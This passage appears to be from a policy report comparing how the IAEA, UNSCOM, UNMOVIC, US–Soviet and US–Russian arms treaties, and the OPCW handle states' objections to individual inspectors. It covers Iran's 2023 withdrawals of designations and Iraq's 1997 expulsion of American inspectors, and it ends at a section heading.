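Grossi first tried to persuade Iran to reverse the withdrawals. He met Eslami in Vienna on 25 September 2023 and argued that they contradicted the joint statement. On 31 October he wrote that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections "as described in Article 9(a)(iii)" of Iran's safeguards agreement, the provision on repeated refusals. By citing it, he came close to making the formal referral to the Board that the agreement allows.

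Eslami's reply reached Grossi on 15 November. He insisted that Iran was within its rights and said the claim about impeded inspections lacked "any legal basis". But he also said he was "exploring possibilities to address the request", which gave the agency some reason to wait. In his statement to the Board a week later (IAEA, 2023), Grossi condemned the withdrawals again but hoped for a prompt solution. He told reporters that losing the inspectors was a "very serious blow" (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). According to Davenport, the Board took no action at that meeting.

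On 5 June 2024, the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, one of several requests in a resolution that was mostly about undeclared nuclear material. Eslami answered the next day that Iran's position was "unchanged" and would "remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Almost seven months earlier, he had said he was exploring possibilities.

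Iran made a partial concession when Grossi visited Tehran on 14 November 2024, a few days before another Board meeting. It agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, which Grossi welcomed, but it did not offer to take back those it had removed. Accepting all four would have replaced half of the reported eight. No public IAEA report seems to record whether Iran accepted any of the four.

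On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The finding did not depend on Iran's refusals of inspectors, which Iran could still defend as within its rights.

### Eslami's offer on American inspectors

Two weeks before that finding, while negotiating with the United States over its nuclear programme, Iran had raised the possibility of admitting American inspectors. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had said in early May that Iran should accept inspections "including by Americans". An adviser to Iran's foreign minister replied that only the IAEA could inspect Iran's nuclear sites.

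In late May Eslami said Iran would "reconsider accepting American inspectors through the IAEA" if the two countries reached an agreement that took Iran's demands into account, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The Americans would be agency staff, so this would not be party-on-party inspection. Eslami promised only to reconsider, and he did not say how many Americans Iran might accept or whether they could visit enrichment plants.

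He also confirmed that the exclusion was deliberate, saying that Iran had "always tried not to accept inspectors" from countries that had been hostile to it, according to Iran Daily's *Iran may allow US inspectors of IAEA if deal reached*. The newspaper added that Iran had become more cautious after sabotage at its nuclear sites, most of which people blamed on Israel. Fear of sabotage is a more understandable reason to exclude particular nationalities than anger at a vote in Vienna, but it does not obviously explain why Iran waited until September 2023 to remove its French and German inspectors.

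Eslami defended the policy as reciprocal: "They do not accept Iranian inspectors either." This was true of the United States, whose statutory ban on certain nationalities covers Iranians. But the US ban hinders the agency much less than Iran's refusals did. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and does not have to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, so the agency has far less to inspect there and can easily manage without Iranians. In Iran, the agency was trying to establish whether a large enrichment programme was peaceful.

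### Designations since the attacks of June 2025

The offer depended on an agreement, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, before there was one.

The IAEA lost far more access through the attacks and Iran's response to them than through all the refusals of inspectors combined. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August and later visited four facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November 2025 Iran ended the agreement under which the two sides had been restoring inspections. Since the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, inspectors seem to have reached only Bushehr, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. The European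 Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), delivered to the Board in September, deplored the absence of any inspections during the reporting period. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

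Much less is public about designations. The IAEA does not seem to have reported that Iran has withdrawn any more since June 2025, or that it has reinstated the inspectors it removed in 2023. Iran evidently still accepts some inspectors, because they have been to Bushehr twice since the second round of attacks. The visits reveal little about how many inspectors it accepts or which countries they come from. Bushehr is a power reactor that runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and inspecting it does not require a centrifuge specialist.

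Who is on the list will matter again if Iran reopens its enrichment sites. In June 2026, after an interim deal between Iran and the United States, Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit them. Iran replied that this could happen only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The inspectors excluded in September 2023 have been away for more than three years, and the 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The inspectors' memory of those halls is therefore less useful than it was. Their understanding of enrichment would still be useful at a fourth plant near Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the attacks and which the agency has never visited or precisely located.

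Iran may also have found a new reason to refuse inspectors. In its November 2026 letter to the IAEA, it complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme and stressed the need to keep the agency's information confidential. Inspectors returning to the enrichment sites would learn the kind of information the reward is for. Iran has cited leaks before when objecting to inspectors, and it could do so again without proving that anyone had taken the money.

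## Iraq's expulsion of American inspectors in 1997

In October 1997, Iraq told the Americans working for the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to leave. Iran's safeguards agreement gave it the right to object to inspectors, but Iraq had no such right. The Security Council had created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to help the IAEA deal with Iraq's nuclear programme. In letters exchanged that May, Iraq promised UNSCOM's personnel "unrestricted freedom of entry and exit", including prompt visas. The terms quoted in *United Nations Special Commission*, the commission's account of itself, include no step at which Iraq could accept or reject a named inspector.

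### Experts on loan

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, many for short assignments, along with aircraft and equipment. By the end of 1996 UNSCOM had spent nearly $120 million in cash, and the governments' help was worth about twice that. By April 1997 more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams. UNSCOM chose them for their technical skill and tried to draw on as many countries as it could.

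Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from July 1997, gave a breakdown of its staff by nationality at a United Nations (1997) press briefing on 11 November. UNSCOM's 180 staff in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain came from 35 countries. Chile supplied the most, 22%, because its crews flew the helicopters. The United States supplied 14%, Britain 11%, New Zealand 9%, Iraq itself 6% and Australia 5%. Excluding the Chileans, Americans made up about 18% of the staff.

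Iraq's figures were much higher. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that Americans had made up 44% of UNSCOM's officers in 1996, according to Inter Press Service. Iraq also sent the Security Council lists of names, attached to Aziz's demand that the Americans leave (Hamdoon, 1997, *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*).

| Group counted | Americans | Who gave the figure |
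| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff in Baghdad, October 1997 | 10 of 100 | Butler |
| All staff, November 1997 | 14% of 180 | Butler |
| "Workers", 1997 | 32% | Aziz |
| "Officers", 1996 | 44% | Aziz |
| Everyone who took part in operations in Iraq, 1991 to 1997 | 555 people | Iraq's list |

Iraq's lists were careless. The longest seems to include Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, twice, and Butler said that a list of "Americans" to be expelled included staff from Britain, Canada and Denmark. But the two sides' figures conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Americans made up a small share of the permanent staff and probably a much larger share of the experts who came for a few weeks. If most of the 555 names are right, Americans may have been nearly half of everyone who had served on a team. Butler said he had no idea how many of the roughly 1,000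 people UNSCOM used each year were American.

Aziz was also unhappy about who held the senior posts. Iraq listed 12 Americans in important positions at headquarters, including the deputy chairman and the director of operations, and asked that the other permanent members of the Security Council also get leading positions. Butler replied by citing Rolf Ekéus, his Swedish predecessor, who had written that UNSCOM's leading experts on chemical and biological weapons were Russian and French. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997), Iraqi officials answered that they wanted "real Russians", which Butler took to mean people who would follow Moscow's instructions.

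### From the demand to the expulsion

On 23 October 1997 the Security Council threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. Russia, China, France, Egypt and Kenya abstained, and Iraq may have thought that the Council was ready to split. Six days later Aziz announced by letter that, from 1 a.m. on 30 October, Iraq would cooperate with UNSCOM only if no American took part in its work inside the country, and that the Americans already there had seven days to leave. He accused them, and others who carried out American policy, of prolonging the inspections so that sanctions on Iraq would never end. He also wanted UNSCOM to stop using an American U-2 surveillance plane, which he said was spying on Iraq's leaders. Later evidence that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to gather information on Iraq made such accusations more credible and gave other states a reason to refuse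 nationals of a hostile power.

Butler suspended all field operations the same day and kept his staff, including the Americans, doing office work in Baghdad. At a United Nations (1997) briefing, he said no country had the right to dictate the nationality of UNSCOM's staff. The IAEA also suspended its monitoring, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the later war. Iraq told the agency that all its inspectors were still welcome, but early on 30 October Iraqi officials at an airfield near Baghdad turned back three Americans, one of whom worked for the IAEA.

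On 3 November Butler tried sending out teams that included Americans. Iraqi officials told a missile team that it could carry on without its American members, but UNSCOM refused. Iraq blocked inspections again on each of the next four days. On 7 November its officials stopped a team from replacing the cassettes in an air sampler, a device that collects traces of chemicals. Butler had told his inspectors not to answer questions about their nationality and to identify themselves only as members of the team. When a journalist asked four days later whether UNSCOM should continue inspecting to keep the process going, Butler said that was "out of the question".

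According to the Acronym Institute, Iraq had postponed the expulsion on 4 November to negotiate with envoys from UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The talks did not change its position, and on 12 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1137. The resolution, reproduced in a United Nations (1997) press release, condemned Iraq for denying inspectors entry "on the grounds of their nationality" and imposed the travel ban. It also listed the refusals by date. Butler had reported them to the Council in a series of letters, so the failed inspections had at least produced a clear record of Iraq's refusals.

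Iraq's answer, which reached UNSCOM's Baghdad office at 5.25 p.m. the next day, was that the Americans had to leave immediately by road for Jordan. Butler (1997), in *Letter dated 13 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*, asked Iraq to let them fly out with the rest of the inspectors in the morning, but Iraq refused and they drove through the night. UNSCOM later reported that there were eight of them, while press reports put the number at six. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Expulsion of Special Commission Members* (1997), Aziz told Annan that UNSCOM could continue its normal work with other officials and that replacements would be welcome. He said Butler would be responsible if the monitors left.

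Butler withdrew them anyway. He told reporters at a United Nations (1997) briefing that he expected about 72 people to fly to Bahrain on 14 November and nine to stay behind to look after the office. He declined to give the nationalities of those staying.

### The return and the question of balance

The United States and Britain were preparing to use force, and Russia looked for a way to prevent it. Aziz met Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, in Moscow on 18 and 19 November and agreed to let UNSCOM back. Russia promised in return to work for a quick end to sanctions if Iraq carried out the Council's resolutions. That night ministers from the Council's five permanent members met in Geneva, with a lower-ranking representative for China. They said in a statement that they hoped Iraq would accept UNSCOM "in its previous composition" (Qin, Dejammet and colleagues, 1997, *Letter dated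 20 November 1997 from the Representatives of China, France...*). Iraq invited all the inspectors back on 20 November. They returned the next day and resumed inspections on 22 November.

Of the 77 monitors who landed in Baghdad, four were American, compared with six before the expulsion, according to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997). Butler attributed the difference to regular rotation, which may be true, since people came and went all the time. But the Jamestown Foundation reported that American officials had said during the crisis that they were willing to have fewer Americans on the team, so the reduction may also have been a quiet concession.

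UNSCOM's 20 commissioners, who advised Butler and each came from a different country, held an emergency session on 21 November. Butler sent their report to the Council in *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997). It recommended approaching governments "on the widest geographical basis" for qualified inspectors, asked them to provide experts who would make the monitoring teams more multinational, and proposed a uniform training programme for monitors. It set no national quotas and gave Iraq no say over who came. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UNSCOM* (1997), the commissioners rejected most of Russia's proposals, although the reported proposals were mainly about sensitive sites and finishing the inspections sooner. The Council endorsed the report on 3 December.

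Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, nevertheless called the discussion of UNSCOM's composition "gratifying from all perspectives". He had some reason to, since UNSCOM's own commissioners now wanted a wider mix of countries, although Butler had said two weeks earlier that "rebalancing" the teams made no sense. By April 1998 more countries were providing experts, though UNSCOM still insisted that it chose them for competence, not nationality.

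### A rule about who chooses

UNSCOM's position amounted to a rule that an inspected state could not remove one nationality from an inspection team, and that if it tried, no inspections would take place. UNSCOM itself could still recruit more widely or rotate people out, so Americans were not guaranteed a place on every team.

The immediate effect of rejecting Iraq's terms was 23 full days without inspections, from 30 October to 21 November. If UNSCOM had accepted them, it would have lost about a tenth of its Baghdad staff and could have continued with the rest. Simple work especially could have continued, since any trained colleague could have changed the cassettes in the air sampler.

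During those days Iraq moved equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras, saying that it feared an American attack, and someone covered or tampered with some of the cameras. Butler warned that Iraq could use two missing fermenters to make significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week. When inspectors returned, Iraq declined to say what had happened to the equipment, and UNSCOM spent several inspections trying to find out. In January 1998 Butler reported no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for prohibited purposes, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998). This may have been luck, or Iraq may have had little left to hide.

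The same report blamed Iraq for a four-month crisis in which UNSCOM made virtually no progress in verifying disarmament. Iraq's rejection of American inspectors explains only part of that lack of progress. By December the main dispute was over access to presidential sites, which Iraq closed to inspectors of every nationality.

Butler gave several reasons for accepting the consequences. He said that honest scientists of other nationalities would reach the same conclusions from the same data. This was a good reply to the charge of American bias, but it also implied that UNSCOM could replace its Americans without harming its findings. He argued more convincingly that few people had the necessary skills and fewer were willing to do the work. To plan surprise inspections, UNSCOM also relied heavily on intelligence that Washington gave to its American members, according to the Christian Science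 Monitor's *Saddam Forces Another Showdown*. Substitutes might not have had this intelligence.

The most important argument was about precedent. "Who would be next?" Butler asked on the first day, suggesting it might be the British. He was proved right less than three months later. On 12 January 1998 Iraq said that an inspection team could not continue because of its members' nationalities. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq complained that too many of them were American or British. UNSCOM again refused to change the team to suit Iraq, and withdrew it. In March, after Annan had negotiated a new agreement in Baghdad, the team returned and entered every site it wanted, including the Ministry of Defence.

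The rule did not stop Iraq from objecting again, but Iraq never got UNSCOM to remove a nationality from a team. UNSCOM could hold this position because Iraq had already agreed to admit its staff, the Security Council backed it with sanctions, and two permanent members were ready to use force. Holding it would be much harder for an inspectorate whose treaty allows states to refuse individual inspectors.

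### UNMOVIC's different staff

UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999).

The new commission, UNMOVIC, kept the right to inspect without notice but changed who the inspectors worked for. UN Security Council Resolution 1284 required them to be international civil servants "drawn from the broadest possible geographical base" and subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. The IAEA's Statute has a similar rule for its staff. According to RFE/RL (2000), UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, who had previously led the IAEA, said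 that UNSCOM's staff had remained under the control of the governments that employed them, or had at least felt loyal to them. UNMOVIC's inspectors would instead all have UN contracts.

The Acronym Institute reported that Blix planned a core staff of 40 in New York and a six-week training course. The resolution required cultural as well as technical training. He let UNSCOM's former inspectors apply because he wanted to keep their knowledge of Iraq, but they had to compete with other applicants for posts. Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* adds that he planned to eventually stop borrowing experts from governments.

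Critics, including some former UNSCOM inspectors, thought that this sacrificed expertise to make the commission more acceptable. UNSCOM itself had warned in April 1998 that the need for weapons expertise might limit the number of countries able to supply inspectors. Someone who has spent a career on nerve agents probably works for a government, and may not want to give up that job for a UN contract. The new rules also did little at first to make inspections acceptable to Iraq, which rejected Resolution 1284 and kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion.

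UNMOVIC then had less than four months in Iraq before it withdrew its inspectors on 18 March 2003. In that time it carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The American-led search after the invasion found none either, so UNMOVIC had not missed an arsenal. This result is only weak evidence of its inspectors' skill, because a poor team would also have found no stocks if none existed.

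UNMOVIC's work on the Al Samoud missile is better evidence. UNSCOM had watched Iraq develop the missile in 1997 and 1998, when its design range was close to the 150-kilometre limit, and had argued with Iraq about its parts. In February 2003 experts convened by UNMOVIC concluded that a later version, the Al Samoud 2, could exceed the limit. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of about 70 by the time it left. Its staff could evidently handle a technical dispute about missiles, though they never had to uncover a hidden biological programme, as UNSCOM had.

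## Inspector lists in US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties

The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow required each side's inspectors to be its own citizens. In 1997, while Iraq was trying to get rid of American inspectors, Russia was therefore admitting all-American teams. The nationality rule makes these treaties an obvious precedent for American and Chinese inspections of each other's AI labs.

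The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in July 1991, reduced their longer-range missiles and heavy bombers. New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. None of the three treaties is still in force.

### Why each side let the other in

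Each government wanted to count the other's missiles and probably trusted nobody else to do it. By sending its own inspectors, it did not have to wonder whether an international official had been careless or had given in to pressure. Neither government had to show its missile bases to inspectors from third countries.

Each government had to admit the other's inspectors on the same terms, and the threat of retaliation discouraged it from turning them away.

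Iraq's main complaint, that UNSCOM's American inspectors were not neutral, did not apply when treaty parties inspected each other. Richard Butler had to defend UNSCOM's Americans as neutral experts, but an American inspecting a Soviet base openly represented Washington. To guard against biased reporting, the INF Treaty had both sides check the measurements. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate with a detailed analysis, an inspector and an escort both had to certify each measurement as they took it.

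Spying was harder to deal with, since any inspector might also work for an intelligence service. The treaties addressed this mostly by restricting what inspectors could do. Soviet escorts met the first American team at the airport in Moscow on 1 July 1988 and stayed with it, according to FAS's *First American Inspections*. New START later barred inspectors from talking to base personnel except through their escorts, and let only the host operate the cameras. A government that controls inspectors' movements this closely has less reason to care who they are, which probably made it easier for both sides to give up most of their right to refuse them.

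### The START I lists

START I had the most detailed rules, set out in FAS's copy of the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Each side kept a list of up to 400 inspectors, who flew in for short visits, and a separate list of up to 300 monitors, who lived beside missile factories. Everyone on both lists had to be a citizen of the inspecting side. The lists gave each person's name, date and place of birth, and passport number if available. Unlike an IAEA proposal, they did not have to give qualifications.

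Either side could change its lists at most once every 21 days, adding no more than 30 inspectors and 25 monitors each time. The US government's commentary on the protocol, which FAS hosts as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, explains that the negotiators set these limits to keep the FBI's workload manageable, because the FBI had to check the background of every proposed Soviet inspector and monitor.

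If Moscow received 30 new American names on 1 March, it had to accept or object to each by 21 March. It then had until 31 March to issue visas valid for at least 24 months to the people it had accepted. Washington could propose another 30 people on 22 March. At that pace, a government could fill an empty list of 400 in about nine months.

The host could object to an inspector only if she was "under indictment for a criminal offense on the territory of the inspected Party", had a criminal conviction, or had previously been expelled by the host. The text is unclear on whether a conviction in another country counted. If the host could have rejected names freely, the limit on additions would have caused trouble, because each rejection would have wasted one of the 30 places.

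These are for-cause objections, which the IAEA's model agreement lacks. A host could not refuse an inspector because she had written a critical report, because it disliked her government's policy, or because it merely suspected her of being an intelligence officer. The expulsion clause did cover people the host had already expelled as spies, and there were many of them, since both countries had expelled each other's diplomats during the Cold War.

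A host government could have abused the clause by expelling an inspector and then citing the expulsion. It could also remove an inspector it had already accepted if it decided that she had broken the rules of inspection, and the other side then had to recall her promptly and delete her name. The protocol let the host decide this itself, so the list of grounds was less strict than it looks, and the main protection against false accusations was the other side's ability to make them too.

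START I required the host to answer when an inspector was proposed, and a host that failed to do so would have broken the treaty. Unlike under the Additional Protocol, however, silence does not seem to have counted as acceptance. The inspector still could not have travelled, because the host's duty to issue visas covered only people it had accepted.

The host also could not easily protect a particular site by refusing inspectors, because it approved them before it knew which base they would visit. For a short-notice inspection, the inspecting side sent the names of its team at least 16 hours before landing and usually named the site between four and 24 hours after the team arrived.

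### Monitors at the factory gate

Under the same START I protocol, a host could reject a proposed monitor or aircrew member by finding that person "unacceptable". Once it had accepted someone, it needed one of the listed reasons to reject them, and this applied to monitors as well as inspectors.

The American commentary attributes the difference to the risk of espionage. Inspectors spent less time in the country than monitors, and their movements were more restricted, so they worried counter-intelligence officers less. The commentary does not explain why aircrew fell under the looser rule. Perhaps the negotiators cared less about aircrew because they did no inspecting and one pilot could easily replace another.

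The American monitors at Votkinsk show why a host state could worry more about resident inspectors than visiting ones. The town was closed to foreigners before the Americans came, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Besides watching the gate, the monitors patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They worked in shifts around the clock, always in pairs. The INF Treaty allowed them leisure trips within 50 kilometres of the plant if their escorts agreed. Inspectors who live near a missile factory for months have time to learn its routines and get to know its workers, whereas visiting inspectors usually had to finish within about a day.

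The negotiators may also have considered how much harm a refusal would do, though this is an inference. The INF Treaty allowed up to 200 names on the list of monitors and up to 30 monitors at a plant, so a host could reject dozens without leaving the gate unwatched. A refusal was likely to do more harm to a short-notice inspection, because the inspecting side had to assemble a team quickly.

Soviet monitors did similar work in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported in early July that 70 Soviet inspectors were stationed at six sites in four western states, 22 of them at the missile plant in Magna, Utah. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), monitoring continued at Votkinsk under START I, and American monitors also worked at Pavlograd in Ukraine until 31 May 1995, when the two governments agreed to stop.

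The Americans left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Republicans blamed their departure on an agreement the Obama administration had made with the Kremlin that October, while Democrats said an earlier deal by the Bush administration had left no choice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) supports the Democrats' account, saying that the Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia then rebuffed American efforts to restore it. New START instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant.

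While START I was in force, Russia could object to proposed monitors one at a time. It later removed all resident monitors, without breaking any rule, by refusing to include them in the next treaty.

### The three treaties compared

START I and New START adapted the INF Treaty's rules on inspector lists. The figures for New START come from the US government's analysis, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials hosts as *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

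| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors on the list | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Resident monitors on the list | 200 | 300 | None |
| Shortest time between changes | No limit | 21 days | 45 days |
| New inspectors per change | No limit below the cap | 30 | 30 |
| Deadline for visas after a first list arrives | 30 days | 25 days after the treaty's entry into force | 30 days |
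| Grounds for refusing an inspector | An offence, a sentence, an expulsion or a breach of inspection rules | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | The same as START I, or earlier removal for breaking the rules |
| Grounds for refusing a proposed monitor | Any | Any | No monitors |

Under the INF Treaty, the host could not initially reject a visiting inspector. Within 20 days of receiving the list, it had to tell the other side that it agreed to every name. It could then have an inspector removed from the list before they travelled, but only on the grounds in the table. The protocol let the host decide for itself whether someone had "ever committed a criminal offense" on its territory, whereas START I required at least an indictment or a conviction.

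The INF Treaty also had to cover missiles on allies' territory. Five NATO countries had hosted American missiles or were due to, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia had Soviet ones. An expulsion by any of these countries was also grounds for removing an inspector from the list. If Britain had expelled a Soviet officer, for example, the United States could have him removed, and he could not inspect American sites either.

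New START added one protection for the host, the right to object when the other side proposed an inspector whom the host had previously had removed for breaking the rules. The *Annex on Inspection Activities*, in a copy hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also requires the inspecting side to recall such a person promptly if she is in the host country.

By 2010, American inspectors had about 35 Russian facilities to check, compared with around 70 under START I, some of them in other former Soviet republics. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 short-notice inspections under START I, although some of the new inspections combined two of the old ones. Only one inspection could take place on each side's territory at a time, and a team had at most ten members. A list of 300 inspectors could therefore supply 30 full teams, while a year's inspections would need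 at most 180 people, even if nobody went twice.

The lists had so many spare names that a few objections would hardly have reduced the number of inspections, but they could have removed a team's best specialist on a particular missile. The limited grounds for objection therefore mattered more for protecting such specialists than for maintaining the number of inspections.

### Objections and quarrels on record

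No published account seems to describe either government rejecting a named inspector under any of the three treaties. Both sides had good reason to avoid objections, because the grounds were narrow and the other side could object in return. But the absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody objected. The governments sent their lists and replies through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a direct channel between the two capitals, and the United States has not released INF notifications. Objections to monitors would have been the easiest to make, since they needed no reason, and perhaps the easiest to keep secret.

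The best-known dispute at Votkinsk was over equipment, not the choice of inspectors. The Americans used an X-ray scanner to check what was inside missile canisters, and in March 1990, while the two sides were arguing about the scanner, a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left the plant. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls it a rare low point in carrying out the INF Treaty.

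The rules stayed in force after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia as parties to START I, and all four took part in inspections in the United States, though Russians carried out most of them. The United States thus had to admit inspectors from three more countries, each of which chose its own.

Visas caused more public trouble than objections did, but only after inspections had already stopped.

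### How the inspections ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty lasted another 18 years. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and Russian violations were a main reason. The treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Because inspections had already ended, the rules about which inspectors each side could refuse played no part in the treaty's end.

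The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, to February 2026, but it expired without an agreement on how to restart inspections.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries closed their airspace to Russian planes. That August, Russia's foreign ministry complained that its inspectors could not reach the United States on equal terms. It said they faced closed airspace along the route and difficulties with visas, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles in travelling to Russia. The US State Department replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections.

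Russia's complaint about flights was at least plausible. New START obliged the United States to issue visas to Russian inspectors and approve their flight plans, but it could not oblige countries along the route to let their plane through. So a Russian inspector on an accepted list could still have had no easy way to reach an American base. That would have been a reason to negotiate new travel arrangements, but it hardly required Russia to close its own bases to inspectors.

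Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection, relying on a clause meant for unusual circumstances at particular sites. The American analysis gives the examples of an air base supporting a military operation and a facility damaged by a natural disaster, and says both sides had agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. This was a refusal of access to sites, since no American inspector could have entered them.

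On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. In June the United States revoked the visas it had issued to Russian inspectors and aircrew, and rejected pending applications. Washington called this a countermeasure to Russia's violations. The measure applied to every Russian inspector, regardless of individual record.

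Reciprocity had protected inspectors for decades but now worked against them, because the threat to exclude the other side's inspectors is effective only if both governments want to keep inspecting. By 2023, Russia had apparently decided that it could do without visits to American bases, at least during the war, so losing its visas did it little harm. Neither government was accepting inspections at all, so neither had to test the limited grounds for objection, and a stricter list would have made no difference.

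New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Wonk podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. No treaty followed. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits but Washington had refused to discuss this under current conditions.

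Putin had offered to observe the limits for a year if the United States did the same. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington for ignoring Moscow's proposals, the Russian state broadcaster reported in *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026). The offer as reported concerned the number of weapons and did not mention inspections. Even if Washington had accepted, each side might have had to check the other's numbers with satellites and other intelligence.

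In late September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had said talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time. In November, Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement does not appear to have included inspections. If the United States and Russia negotiate a new treaty, they could copy the old rules on lists fairly easily, but they would have to recruit many of the inspectors again. Inspectors last visited a missile base under New START in early 2020, and some have presumably retired.

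## Chemical weapons inspectors and Syria's refusal of a visa

The OPCW sends one list of inspectors to all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and each government decides whom to accept. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, each wrote a list for only the other to check. The Convention is stricter about states that don't respond to proposed inspectors, or object to them late, than the IAEA's model agreement is. Syria still kept one OPCW expert out for about two years from 2021 by withholding a visa.

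### One list for every member

*Verification Annex, Part II, General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gave the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, 30 days from the Convention's entry into force to send out the first list of inspectors, so the deadline was 29 May 1997. The list gives much the same details as an IAEA proposal, so a government can pick out a nationality or specialism it dislikes. Later additions go through the same procedure.

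Anyone on the list becomes a designated inspector for a state unless its government rejects them in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. The rule has a small gap, because the annex has no provision for a government that never acknowledges the list. The Additional Protocol avoids this gap by counting a posted notice as received.

An inspector may not work anywhere under the control of a state that has rejected her. If one member has a facility on another's territory, both must have accepted her. For example, if Russia had a laboratory in Belarus, either government could keep her out.

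Because a later objection takes effect only after 30 days, a government can very rarely exclude an inspector at the last minute. Suppose it hears on 1 March that a sharp-eyed inspector may be on the next team, and objects that day. She remains eligible until 31 March. If the Secretariat announces an inspection on 20 March and names her on the team, the government may not ask for her removal. To exclude her, it would have had to anticipate her selection about a month ahead and object then.

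The annex requires governments to accept enough inspectors but does not say how many, so a government might reject half of the OPCW's inspectors and still argue that it had complied. If the Director-General thinks that rejections leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the OPCW's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council.

This clause is broader than the IAEA's, which refers to "repeated refusal", and rejecting a single indispensable specialist could be enough for a referral. But this clause covers only the "non-acceptance of proposed inspectors", so a government could argue that it does not apply to objections against people already designated. It also doesn't say what the Council should do about a referral.

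### Who may join a challenge inspection

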